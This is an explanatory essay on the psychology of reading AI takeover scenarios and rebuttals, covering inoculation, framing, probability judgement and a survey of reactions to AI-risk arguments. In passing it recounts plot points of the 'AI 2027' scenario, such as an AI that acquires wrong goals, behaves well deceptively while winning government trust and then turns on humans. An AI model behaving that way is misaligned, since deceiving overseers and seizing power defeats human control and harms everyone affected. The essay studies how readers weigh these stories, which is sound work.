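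This is much more data than the critics had, but Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that it all came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the group's experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't correct it. He also cites an independent study from 2024, which found that inoculation made people more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false.

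Seabrooke and colleagues tried to explain the most favourable result for *Bad News*, an experiment with 1,002 Indian participants in which discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. That experiment used different headlines before and after the game, and the later ones may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indians but swapped the two sets for half of them. Discrimination did not improve. Distrust did not clearly rise either, so this result doesn't support the critics' whole case. The study had no control group, used only two true headlines in each test, and was too small to detect a very small effect.

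Part of the dispute may be about the size of the effect. In the experiments Seabrooke and colleagues list, discrimination usually improved slightly after the game, often by too little to distinguish from chance in a single study. Pooling many studies could reveal a small real improvement. The disagreement about distrust is harder to resolve. In one experiment, distrust rose by 0.55 even in the control group, so merely answering the questions twice may make people more suspicious, but it rose much more among players (1.40).

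Other kinds of inoculation seem to do better. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies of games and other methods. Inoculation led people to rate misinformation as 0.36 standard deviations less credible and real information as 0.20 more credible. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one type of inoculation made people slightly better at recognizing false arguments for delaying climate action but did not meaningfully change how they judged true statements.

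The evidence suggests that at least some kinds of inoculation modestly improve judgement, but it doesn't show that every kind avoids general distrust. A warning alone seems riskier than a refutation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment in which a general warning about misleading posts lowered belief in both true and false headlines. Telling people that "AI doom stories are hype", or that "AI companies always play down the risks", might have the same effect.

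### Reading the reply first, or the scenario first

Inoculation researchers can count it as a success when people reject a false headline, but nobody knows whether *AI 2027* or any of the replies to it is true. Readers also can't tell whether a scenario is true from the techniques it uses. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) explain in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* that researchers chose the test posts for an inoculation game mainly because the posts used a manipulation technique, and that some might be partly true. A frightening story about AI may also use emotional language and still be right.

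Suppose a reader starts with Buterin's reply and then reads *AI 2027*. When she reaches the biological attack, she already knows his objection that people could have built much better defences by then. If the objection is good, she is right to be less convinced by the attack. But the scenario's account of how Agent-4 came to have the wrong goals may be new to her. McGuire's 1961 results suggest she would be as open to that account as anyone else. Banas and Rains's results suggest she would resist it too, even though she has read no answer to it.

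Now suppose she starts with *AI 2027*. In the race ending, an AI wins the government's trust before it turns on humans. If a counter-scenario later describes AI systems that behave well for years, she can reply that deceptive systems would do the same. This objection is reasonable, and good behaviour should reassure her less because of it. But if misbehaviour would have worried her more, good behaviour should still count as some evidence that the systems are safe.

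To see how much the reading order could matter, suppose the scenario has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the reply has a ratio of 1/2. At full weight, the two together multiply the odds any reader gives to takeover by 1.5. Suppose also that inoculation makes readers give too little weight to whichever text they read second. The scenario's ratio falls to 1.5 for those who read the reply first, and the reply's ratio rises to 3/4 for those who read the scenario first.

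| | Sceptic | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 5% | 40% |
| After both, with full weight on each | 7% | 50% |
| After both, reply first | 4% | 33% |
| After both, scenario first | 11% | 60% |

If everyone reads the texts in the same order, inoculation makes them all more worried or all less worried than the arguments justify, but the gap between them in log-odds stays the same. If each reader starts with the text from their own side, the sceptic ends at 4% and the worried reader at 60%, so the gap grows from 35 percentage points to 56, and it grows in log-odds too. If each starts with the other side's text, they end at 11% and 33%, and the gap shrinks to 23 points. Since people seldom seek out opposing views, many will probably read their own side's text first, and inoculation could then polarize them.

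These ratios are invented, and the real effect may be much smaller. McGuire doubted that his results would extend to controversial beliefs. People who know that others dispute their view already have a reason to find arguments for it, and they might avoid refutations that remind them of strong objections. Someone who follows the debate about AI is probably in this position. Someone who has never considered that AI might take control is more like McGuire's students, though she may be less sure of her view than they were that brushing their teeth was good for them.

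Researchers could study inoculation on AI forecasts without knowing the future. They could randomly assign people to read either a rebuttal or an unrelated text. Each person would then read, also at random, a sound argument from a scenario or a version with a deliberate error, such as a growth rate that doesn't match the data it cites. The rebuttal would have improved people's judgement if it made them reject only the flawed version more often, but made them more distrustful if they rejected both versions more often.

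## Do rival stories cancel each other out?

Opposing messages roughly cancel out on average when people encounter them together and find them about equally convincing. If one seems stronger, opinion usually moves towards it. If days or weeks separate them, most people lean towards the one they encountered last. Almost all of this evidence comes from short political arguments, and individual readers' views can change a lot even when the average stays steady.

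### How stories persuade

People tend to argue less with a story than with an editorial. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, attributed this to "transportation", an absorption in the story that takes up a reader's attention, feelings and mental imagery. Someone picturing OpenBrain's oversight committee voting 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 has less attention left for asking whether a real committee would vote that way.

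In their first experiment, 97 people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed they were, the more their beliefs matched the story and the better they thought of its protagonists. In a second experiment, with 69 people, highly absorbed readers noticed fewer "false notes", or passages that rang untrue. In later experiments, labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

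Readers may become absorbed in a story partly because they agree with it, since it is hard to stay absorbed while spotting errors. To address this, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that made the story less absorbing. These readers' beliefs matched the story less, which suggests that absorption does help to persuade.

Green and Appel (2024) explain that how absorbed readers become depends on the reader and the situation as well as the text. A worried reader could therefore become absorbed in the same scenario that a sceptic keeps stopping to object to. If so, the scenario would have a larger effect on the reader who already half believed it.

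Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, pooled studies of how far stories move people towards the views they express:

| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Correlation with reading or watching the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 |
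| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, more than three times the typical effect in Coppock's survey experiments. The figure for behaviour is the highest but is based on only five studies. Braddock and Dillard found mixed results on whether it mattered that a story was fictional.

Stories about health seem to have less effect. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of only 0.063. Audio and video stories had a clear effect, but printed ones did not. This is a reason to be cautious about how much *AI 2027* persuades people, since most of them read it, though readers have much less time to become absorbed in a health leaflet.

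Stories are not always more persuasive than statistics. According to *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, a meta-analysis of health communication trials, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Its explanation is that beliefs and attitudes depend more on thinking, and intentions more on feeling. Comparisons of stories with other kinds of message have had mixed results, and the differences tend to be small.

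### Two frames at the same time

Most research on competing messages is about frames, which emphasize one consideration over others. For example, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) note that people oppose estate taxes more when they hear them called double taxation. *AI 2027* emphasizes how humans could lose control of AI, whereas Buterin's reply emphasizes how they could defend themselves. Both texts also make claims about what will happen, so they are more than frames.

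In 2004, the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported an experiment in which they asked people whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Support was 85% when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, and 45% when it began by mentioning the risk of violence.

Other people heard both considerations, and their answers depended more on their own political principles than did the answers of people who heard only one. Sniderman and Theriault concluded that earlier researchers had exaggerated the power of framing by showing people one side at a time, which rarely happens in a real political argument.

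Readers could mistake this result for polarization. Someone who cares most about free speech and someone who cares most about public order may give similar answers after hearing only about violence, and different answers after hearing about free speech as well. But they may have disagreed just as much before anyone framed the question.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when one frame is stronger. In a 2007 study, they had one group of people rate how convincing they found arguments for and against a proposal to manage urban growth, then asked other people about the proposal. The strong arguments were that the plan would preserve open space and that it would raise housing costs. The weak ones were that it would build stronger communities and that the issue was too complicated for voters to decide.

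When two strong frames opposed each other, they roughly cancelled out, leaving average opinion close to that of people who had read neither. A strong frame beat a weak one, even when the weak one was repeated. Chong and Druckman concluded that the quality of frames matters more than how often people hear them.

"Strong" here means that people found an argument convincing, whether or not it was correct. A takeover scenario could therefore sway readers more than a sounder reply. The experiment also doesn't show what makes an argument strong, so a writer would have to test a counter-scenario on readers to find out whether it is as convincing as the scenario it answers.

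### When days or weeks pass between them

Few people will read *AI 2027* and a reply to it in one sitting. In 2010, Chong and Druckman published two experiments in which people saw opposing frames either together or some time apart. One was again about urban growth, and the other was about the Patriot Act, a 2001 law that gave American authorities wider powers to investigate terrorism. Some arguments about the law stressed the threat of terrorism, and others stressed civil liberties.

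Opposing frames again cancelled each other out when people encountered them together. When the frames came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

Suppose a takeover scenario has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a counter-scenario has a ratio of 1/3, so together they should leave everyone's credence unchanged. Suppose also that half of the first text's effect on log-odds has faded by the time people read the second, which is close to the rate Coppock found over ten days. The table shows readers' credences immediately after the second text.

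| | Sceptic | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 5% | 40% |
| Both read together | 5% | 40% |
| Takeover scenario first, counter-scenario later | 3% | 28% |
| Counter-scenario first, takeover scenario later | 8% | 54% |

As with inoculation, the gap in log-odds stays the same if both camps read the texts in the same order. But fading widens the gap when each reader finishes with their own side's text, whereas inoculation widens it when each reader starts with that text. In this example, finishing with their own side's text would leave the camps at 3% and 54%, a gap of 51 percentage points instead of 35. The second text's effect will fade too, so this gap would probably shrink again unless they kept reading.

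Under Bayes' rule, the order of the texts would not matter. These readers prefer the later text because they have forgotten some of what they learned from the earlier one, not because of a bad argument. Someone who rereads the first text, or takes notes, should be less affected by the order.

Chong and Druckman found that some people hold on to the first message they read. They encouraged this in some participants by asking them to rate how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the policy. Others rated how dynamic the wording of each statement was, which did not require them to form an opinion. Those who had judged the policy as they read had more stable opinions, and a later message affected them less.

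In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman likewise found that people who were motivated to form strong opinions after the first frame tended to defend those opinions against later frames. The best time to reply to a message therefore depends on the audience. A counter-scenario published months after *AI 2027* may work well on people who half remember it, but less well on people who have since argued for it in public.

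In most framing experiments, participants can't choose what to read between the first message and the last. In a health care policy experiment that lasted several weeks, Druckman and colleagues let some participants choose. These participants mostly kept the opinions they had formed after the first message and rejected later messages, much as if they had read the first one several times. Chong and Druckman's finding that the latest message usually has the most influence may therefore apply mainly to people who don't read about the subject on their own in between. Readers who become interested in AI takeover after reading *AI 2027* can easily find more on the subject, so the first scenario may matter most for many of them.

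### Three ways for the average to stay the same

When researchers report that two messages cancelled out, they usually mean that people who saw both had the same average opinion as people who saw neither. That could happen because nobody's opinion changed, because everyone's opinion changed and then changed back, or because the opposing camps moved apart by equal amounts.

Suppose two sceptics and two worried readers read a takeover scenario and then a counter-scenario. The cells show each reader's credence in AI takeover before reading, after the first text, and after both.

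| | Nobody moves | Everyone moves and returns | The camps move apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic A | 5% → 5% → 5% | 5% → 10% → 5% | 5% → 3% → 1% |
| Sceptic B | 10% → 10% → 10% | 10% → 18% → 10% | 10% → 8% → 6% |
| Worried reader C | 40% → 40% → 40% | 40% → 57% → 40% | 40% → 42% → 44% |
| Worried reader D | 45% → 45% → 45% | 45% → 62% → 45% | 45% → 47% → 49% |
| Average | 25% → 25% → 25% | 25% → 37% → 25% | 25% → 25% → 25% |

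The final average is 25% in every case, but when the camps move apart, the gap between them grows from 35 to 43 percentage points. The average would also have stayed at 25% if the camps had moved toward each other by equal amounts.

A group that reads only one of the texts can show whether readers' beliefs never changed or changed and then returned. If that group's beliefs change and those of the group that reads both do not, each text probably had an effect that the other undid. The distinction matters because many people stop after one text. Reader C would stay at 57% if she never read the reply, but if neither text changed anyone's beliefs, skipping the reply would make no difference.

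For short political messages, the evidence suggests that one message moves opinion and an opposing message moves it back. In the experiments by Sniderman and Theriault and by Chong and Druckman, single frames moved opinion, so people were not ignoring them. Coppock reanalysed and repeated the Patriot Act experiment for *Persuasion in Parallel*, and found in the book that opposing groups generally move in the same direction. If messages move both groups the same way when read separately, they are unlikely to regularly drive the groups apart when read together.

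People may still return to their original beliefs to different degrees. They may differ in which side they find more convincing, which could be why opposing videos left Guess and Coppock's viewers with more varied opinions about the minimum wage. Two rival scenarios could likewise move many readers a little in either direction while leaving the average unchanged, even if neither camp moved as a whole.

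### A vivid future against an uneventful one

Researchers have rarely tested full-length stories about rival futures against each other. The messages in the framing experiments ranged from a phrase in a question to a short article, so hardly anyone could have become absorbed in them. In the experiments on stories, people usually read or watched one story without a rival. We can therefore only guess how absorption changes the effect of hearing rival stories.

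It is easiest to guess which story will persuade readers more when only one is dramatic. *AI 2027* has spies, secret deals and a vote that decides the fate of humanity, while in the "Plateau" scenario progress slows. A reader absorbed in *AI 2027* may miss the weak steps in its argument, then read "Plateau" more critically. Detail can also make a story seem more probable, whether or not the story is absorbing. So two accounts might not cancel out even if their arguments are equally good.

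But a less dramatic story can still be persuasive. A reader who has followed AI closely may be quite convinced by an account in which progress slows when data run short, because she can compare it with what she knows. An uneventful account also has more room for trends and numbers. If the findings on health messages carry over, trends and numbers could affect her beliefs more than a plot does, while the takeover story has more effect on what she intends to do. She might return to her original credence of 40% and still be more willing than before to sign a petition to slow AI development. Researchers who asked only about her credence would conclude that the two scenarios had cancelled out.

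The "Optimistic" timeline is an eventful counter-scenario, with an invasion and engineers who destroy their own factory, so it might absorb readers as much as *AI 2027* does. But comparing it with "Plateau" would be a poor test of vividness, because the two also give different reasons for slow progress. A better experiment would present one slow future either as a story with characters or as a plain report with the same facts and reasons. Everyone would also read the same takeover scenario, with the order chosen at random. If the story offset more of the takeover scenario's effect than the report did, the narrative form would be the likely cause.

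Researchers would also have to record who finishes each text. Someone who gives up on a scenario after two pages because it is dull may end with the same credence as someone who found its argument weak. If researchers analysed only the people who finished both texts, their sample would consist of unusually patient readers, and perhaps of people who already thought slow progress likely.

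## Does reading several detailed scenarios make each seem more likely?

Reading about several possible futures probably makes each seem somewhat more likely, at least to readers who judge them one at a time. When people rate three or more rival outcomes separately, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 100%. This evidence comes from short questions about illnesses, elections and lost hunters, not from long stories. Some kinds of detail have no effect, and others make an outcome seem less likely.

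### Judging descriptions instead of events

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death from a natural cause" describes the same event as "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause", but people may find the longer description more probable. In the theory, each description has a certain support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability depends on relative support:

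judged probability of A rather than B = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Unpacking a description of an event means listing the forms the event could take. According to Tversky and Koehler, this usually increases support for the event and therefore its judged probability, a result called the unpacking effect. The list can remind people of forms they had overlooked or draw their attention to ones they already knew about.

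In Tversky and Koehler's example of deaths in the United States, people who judged natural causes separately put the probability that a death was due to heart disease at 22%, cancer at 18% and other natural causes at 33%, a total of 73%. People who judged natural causes as a whole said 58%. Roughly nine in ten American deaths are natural, so judging the causes separately brought people's estimates closer to the actual figure.

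Experts make the same kind of error. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list that added appendicitis and two other diagnoses. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%, although these covered the same possibilities.

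The doctors knew their answers had to add up to 100%, so the extra diagnoses took probability away from the original ones. The probability they gave gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

A longer list of possibilities can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a head scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended the scan. When it also named four conditions affecting the brain or the area around it, 32% did, although the symptoms were the same.

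### Why two answers add up and four do not

Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four possible outcomes, knowing that colleagues were judging the others.

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
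| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the four averages should add up to 100%. All four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Here, unlike in the example of natural deaths, naming an outcome made people's judgements less accurate.

The error disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Among 149 medical students, some judged the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay and put it at 78%, while others judged his chance of dying there and put it at 21%, for a total of 99%.

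Support theory explains the difference. With two outcomes, both groups compare the same two descriptions, so their answers add up to 100% whatever the support for each. With four outcomes, someone who judges the chance of death in hospital compares it with a vague "anything else" and gives too little weight to the three outcomes it covers. Suppose each of the four has a support of 1, but people give "anything else" a support of 1.5 instead of 3. They then judge each outcome to be 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, likely, and the four judgments add up to 160%.

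The answers for survival and death did not add up to more than 100%, so people were not overestimating everything they were asked about. They may instead take a question as a hint that the outcome is likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking each person what percentage of couples had as many children as the last digit of that person's phone number. Nobody could take their own phone number as a hint, but the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

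There are exceptions even with two outcomes. In 1999, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others how likely the reverse was. The average answers added up to less than 100%, perhaps because people knew little that supported either claim.

### Evidence that seems to favour every outcome

A piece of evidence can make several rival outcomes seem more likely at once. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people at Stanford that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. Participants judged the probability of each major separately. All but 7 gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, even though they were told that a 35% chance of one major meant a 65% chance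 of one of the others.

The totals were higher for courses typical of social science students, such as statistics, than for unusual ones, such as modern physics. A statistics course fits all four majors, but it can't make all four more probable at once. Koehler and colleagues explain that people examine the alternatives less thoroughly when they see strong evidence for the outcome they are judging.

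In their model, the weight that people give to the alternatives falls as support for the named outcome rises:

weight on the alternatives = 1 − b × support for the named outcome

Suppose b is 0.1 and each of the four majors has a support of 2. The weight is then 0.8, each major has a probability of 2/(2 + 0.8 × 6), or 29%, and the total is about 118%. If the evidence raises every support to 5, the weight falls to 0.5, each probability rises to 40%, and the total rises to 160%. Under the ordinary rules of probability, evidence that strengthened all four equally would leave every probability at 25%.

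News about AI could have the same effect. A report that companies have doubled their spending on AI might seem like evidence for an AI takeover, a boom under human control and a financial crash. Someone who considers each outcome separately could then find all three more likely.

### Five routes to takeover

Suppose a reader gives AI takeover by 2035 a 10% probability. Later she considers five mutually exclusive routes: AI systems first gain power by winning a government's trust, by seizing weapons, by taking over the economy, by helping a small group stage a coup, or in some other way. She gives each route 4%, which adds up to 20%.

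Her answers contradict each other, but the arithmetic doesn't show which is wrong. She may have forgotten some routes when she said 10%, or she may have given 4% to routes that deserved 1%. She could check by asking whether she would accept 20% as her answer to the original question.

A study of search planners suggests that such a reader would raise her overall estimate only a little. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, gave 32 experienced planners a map and a fictional report of a missing deer hunter. They estimated the probability that he was inside a marked search area and the probability that he had left it. Half then assigned a probability to each of five ways he could have left, and the other half assigned one to each of five parts of the search area. Both groups then repeated their overall estimates.

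Planners who had considered the five ways out raised their estimate of the chance that he had left, from 19% to 22%. Those who had considered parts of the search area lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The groups' changes clearly differed, but only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate of the possibility they had broken into parts. Most planners also gave the five parts probabilities that added up to more than their first estimate for the whole. The reader with five routes to takeover might therefore raise their estimate from 10% to 12% or 13%, rather than to 20%.

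Even a small error of this kind can matter. Hill writes that searchers most often fail to find someone in time because the person has left the search area and planners have not extended it soon enough. He suggests that planners underestimate this possibility because they divide the search area into many parts but treat everywhere else as a single option. A reader who knows five detailed takeover stories but groups everything else under "no takeover" could similarly underestimate the chance of no takeover.

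### One takeover scenario and several replies

Counter-scenarios can correct that imbalance by unpacking "no takeover". Suppose a reader's support is 1 for takeover and 9 for "no takeover", so she gives takeover a probability of 10%. Reading *AI 2027* raises her support for takeover to 2 and her credence in it to 18%. She then reads Buterin's reply, the "Optimistic" timeline, and "Plateau", which describe three ways humans could stay in control. Her support for "no takeover" rises from 9 to 13.5, and her credence in takeover falls to 13%.

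In this model, the odds equal the ratio of the two supports, so unpacking changes the odds just as evidence does. The change can be reasonable if the reader had never thought of a chip shortage. But if she already knew about all the possibilities, she has changed her estimate only because someone described them in more detail.

The number of scenarios could therefore influence readers regardless of how good the arguments are. If readers divide 100% among all the futures they have read about, each extra counter-scenario will probably lower the probability they give to takeover, as the extra diagnoses did for gastroenteritis. If they judge each future separately, they may overestimate the probability of every one, including takeover.

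Probabilities that add up to more than 100% are a mistake only if the futures exclude each other. AI progress could stall in 2028, as in "Plateau", and resume in time for a takeover in 2034. So a reader could consistently give a 70% probability to progress stalling at some point before 2035 and a 40% probability to a takeover by 2035.

### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

Takeover could happen by any one of the routes, so adding another route can't make it less probable. A story is a series of events that must all happen, so each added event lowers the story's probability or leaves it unchanged. People who judge a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone commit the conjunction fallacy.

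Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, found that both lay people and experts judged some detailed scenarios more likely than broader ones that included them. In their best-known problem, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Political forecasters made the same error when they judged a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations more likely than such a break for any reason.

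The invasion made the break easier to believe because it supplied a cause. The events in *AI 2027* may work the same way. The race between the United States and China explains why the oversight committee keeps using Agent-4, and the committee's vote explains how Agent-4 gets to design its successor. Readers absorbed in the story may also notice fewer implausible steps.

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step likely might guess a much higher figure. Even if each step had a 95% chance, the probability of the whole story would be only about 60%.

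But 11% is the probability of that particular story, not of AI takeover. In *AI 2027*, the committee could vote 7–3 instead of 6–4, or the company could have no such committee, and an AI might still take control. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one scenario and concludes that takeover is improbable has ignored the other ways it could happen. The same calculation would also give the "Optimistic" timeline a low probability, because it requires a trade war, an invasion of Taiwan and the destruction of a chip factory, but AI progress could slow for other reasons.

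Readers can at least check that they don't rate a story as more likely than its ending. The race ending of *AI 2027* includes an AI takeover by 2030. Someone who gives that story a 15% chance but gives a takeover by 2035 only 10% has made the same mistake as people who thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

### Imagining an outcome

People may find an outcome more likely just because they have pictured it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined Ford winning. The comparison can't show whether both groups changed their expectations or only one did.

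Carroll's other experiment had mixed results. He asked 93 students to imagine the previous year's college football champions having either a good season or a bad one. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major post-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

In both experiments, some students also explained why the imagined event had happened, but this did not change their predictions any further. Carroll concluded that imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily, and that people take this ease as a sign that the event is likely. If so, a scenario that readers struggle to picture might have little effect, or even make its outcome seem less likely.

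The effect extends to events in people's own lives. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and participants came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In a 1991 review of research on imagining and explaining, Koehler argued that people become more confident in a hypothesis when they temporarily treat it as true, because they then interpret other evidence on that assumption.

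Readers of a scenario spend much longer imagining an outcome than Carroll's students did. If imagining takeover makes it seem more likely, imagining a future without it could undo some of the effect. Lord, Lepper and Preston proposed a similar remedy in 1984, which was to have people consider the opposite. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to break down broad categories and compare possibilities described in equal detail.

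### When detail makes an outcome seem less likely

Support theory predicts that unpacking an event into specific cases will raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged, but some experiments have found that unpacking lowers the probability. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports that people judged "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" to be less likely than "death from a natural cause".

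They studied this with 162 students in Britain and the United States. One question was about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that she hated some types of pets. Others got a version that named an example, which either fit the description ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or did not ("horses or some other types of pets").

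Across seven questions of this kind, the average answer was 56% without an example, 57% with a typical one and 45% with an untypical one. Students who had memorized a list containing the untypical example before answering gave an average of 55%. The untypical example therefore lowered estimates only when the question itself included it.

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that typical examples had no effect on the judged probability, while untypical ones lowered it. They argue that people already think of typical cases when they read a general description, so naming those cases doesn't change their estimate. An untypical case may lower the estimate if people average how well the examples fit instead of adding up their chances.

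Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that the basic unpacking effect "is not a robust phenomenon". They point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky, in their 1997 work on support theory, predicted it three times and observed it twice. This criticism applies to experiments that compare a short description with a longer one in a single question. It is weaker against the finding that separate estimates for several outcomes add up to too much, because the physicians and Stanford participants never judged a longer description.

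Estimates also depend on whether people are asked for probabilities or frequencies. *Support Theory* reports that totals exceed 100% by less when people estimate frequencies. The conjunction fallacy is much rarer when people estimate how many out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, though psychologists disagree about why. Frequencies are harder to use for AI takeover, because nobody can count how often it has happened in similar worlds.

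The findings on atypical examples suggest that a strange plot could make AI takeover seem less likely than no plot would. Someone who imagines takeover as a gradual loss of human influence may find the biological attack in *AI 2027* far-fetched, and lower her estimate of the chance of takeover in any form.

### Inflation and polarization

If both camps raise their estimates of every future they read about, their estimates are inflated, but the camps have not necessarily polarized. Suppose a sceptic and a worried reader consider three futures for 2035, exactly one of which must happen: AI takeover, a lasting stall in AI progress, or powerful AI under human control. Both people read a detailed story about each future and then judge each one separately. Each story doubles the odds they give to the future it describes.

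| Future | Sceptic before | Sceptic after | Worried reader before | Worried reader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 5% | 9.5% | 40% | 57% |
| Progress stalls | 60% | 75% | 15% | 26% |
| Powerful AI under human control | 35% | 52% | 45% | 62% |
| Total | 100% | 136% | 100% | 145% |

After reading the stories, both people became more confident that takeover would happen, but also that progress would stall and that humans would stay in control. If each person's answers are scaled down to add up to 100%, the probability of takeover is 7% for the sceptic and 39% for the worried reader, close to where they started. Researchers who asked only about takeover would miss this and conclude that the stories had alarmed both people and widened the gap between them.

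Detailed scenarios could still polarize readers who disagree about what a typical takeover would look like. A worried reader may recognize the events of *AI 2027* as what she already feared, and her estimate of the chance of a takeover may stay the same or rise. A sceptic may find the same events bizarre and lower his estimate. Sloman and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they compared typical with atypical examples and did not test readers who disagree about which examples are typical.

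## How do ordinary readers respond to arguments and stories about AI risk?

Most people give the same answer about AI risk before and after reading a short argument that AI is dangerous. Those who do change their answer usually become more worried, but in the one survey that printed counterarguments under the arguments, they usually became less worried. Researchers have rarely checked whether sceptics and worried readers moved in opposite directions, and no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read *AI 2027* or a counter-scenario.

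### Arguments with and without counterarguments

The closest test is an informal survey of about 570 Americans, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. The survey had four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

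One argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* has four steps: people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, they won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, the systems will be competent enough to gain power, and so AI systems will mostly control the future. The first counterargument listed below it is that AI systems may not tend to have bad goals.

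In the first round, participants saw the counterarguments too. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If those who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Because participants had read a case on both sides, the fall was not a backfire.

AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 participants, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points). Only about 175 people changed their estimates, 100 upward and 75 downward. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests.

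AI Impacts attributes the difference between the rounds to the counterarguments. That is plausible, but the rounds involved different people, who were not randomly assigned to see the counterarguments or not. The first round was also very small. The format resembled a two-sided message without refutation. One reader of the post suggested adding a response to each counterargument, which would show whether people were reacting to the objections themselves or just to the last word being against the argument.

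### How much of the movement was noise?

Some participants typed a number, some used a slider, and others clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those who used a slider changed their answers more often, in both directions. AI Impacts points out that it is hard to select the same number twice if you don't remember it. Some of the apparent changes of mind were therefore inconsistencies in how people answered, which also make corrections seem to backfire.

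People who answered using buttons also gave lower estimates before reading any argument. Nathan Young, who helped run the survey, suggests that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. So whether someone counts as a sceptic may depend partly on the answer format. Across all formats, the average first estimate was 24% but the median was 11%, because a minority gave very high figures.

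One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though only two arguments did worse at raising their estimates of the risk. A commenter on the copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* posted to the LessWrong forum noted that someone could find it a convincing argument about music without seeing any threat in it. Ratings of the other arguments were also hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

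The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising readers' estimates. Commenters pointed out that its text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. Most readers who start above 5% and trust the experts should lower their estimates, while someone who starts at 1% should raise theirs. The argument could therefore have brought sceptics and worried readers closer together while lowering the average, but AI Impacts did not report whether this happened.

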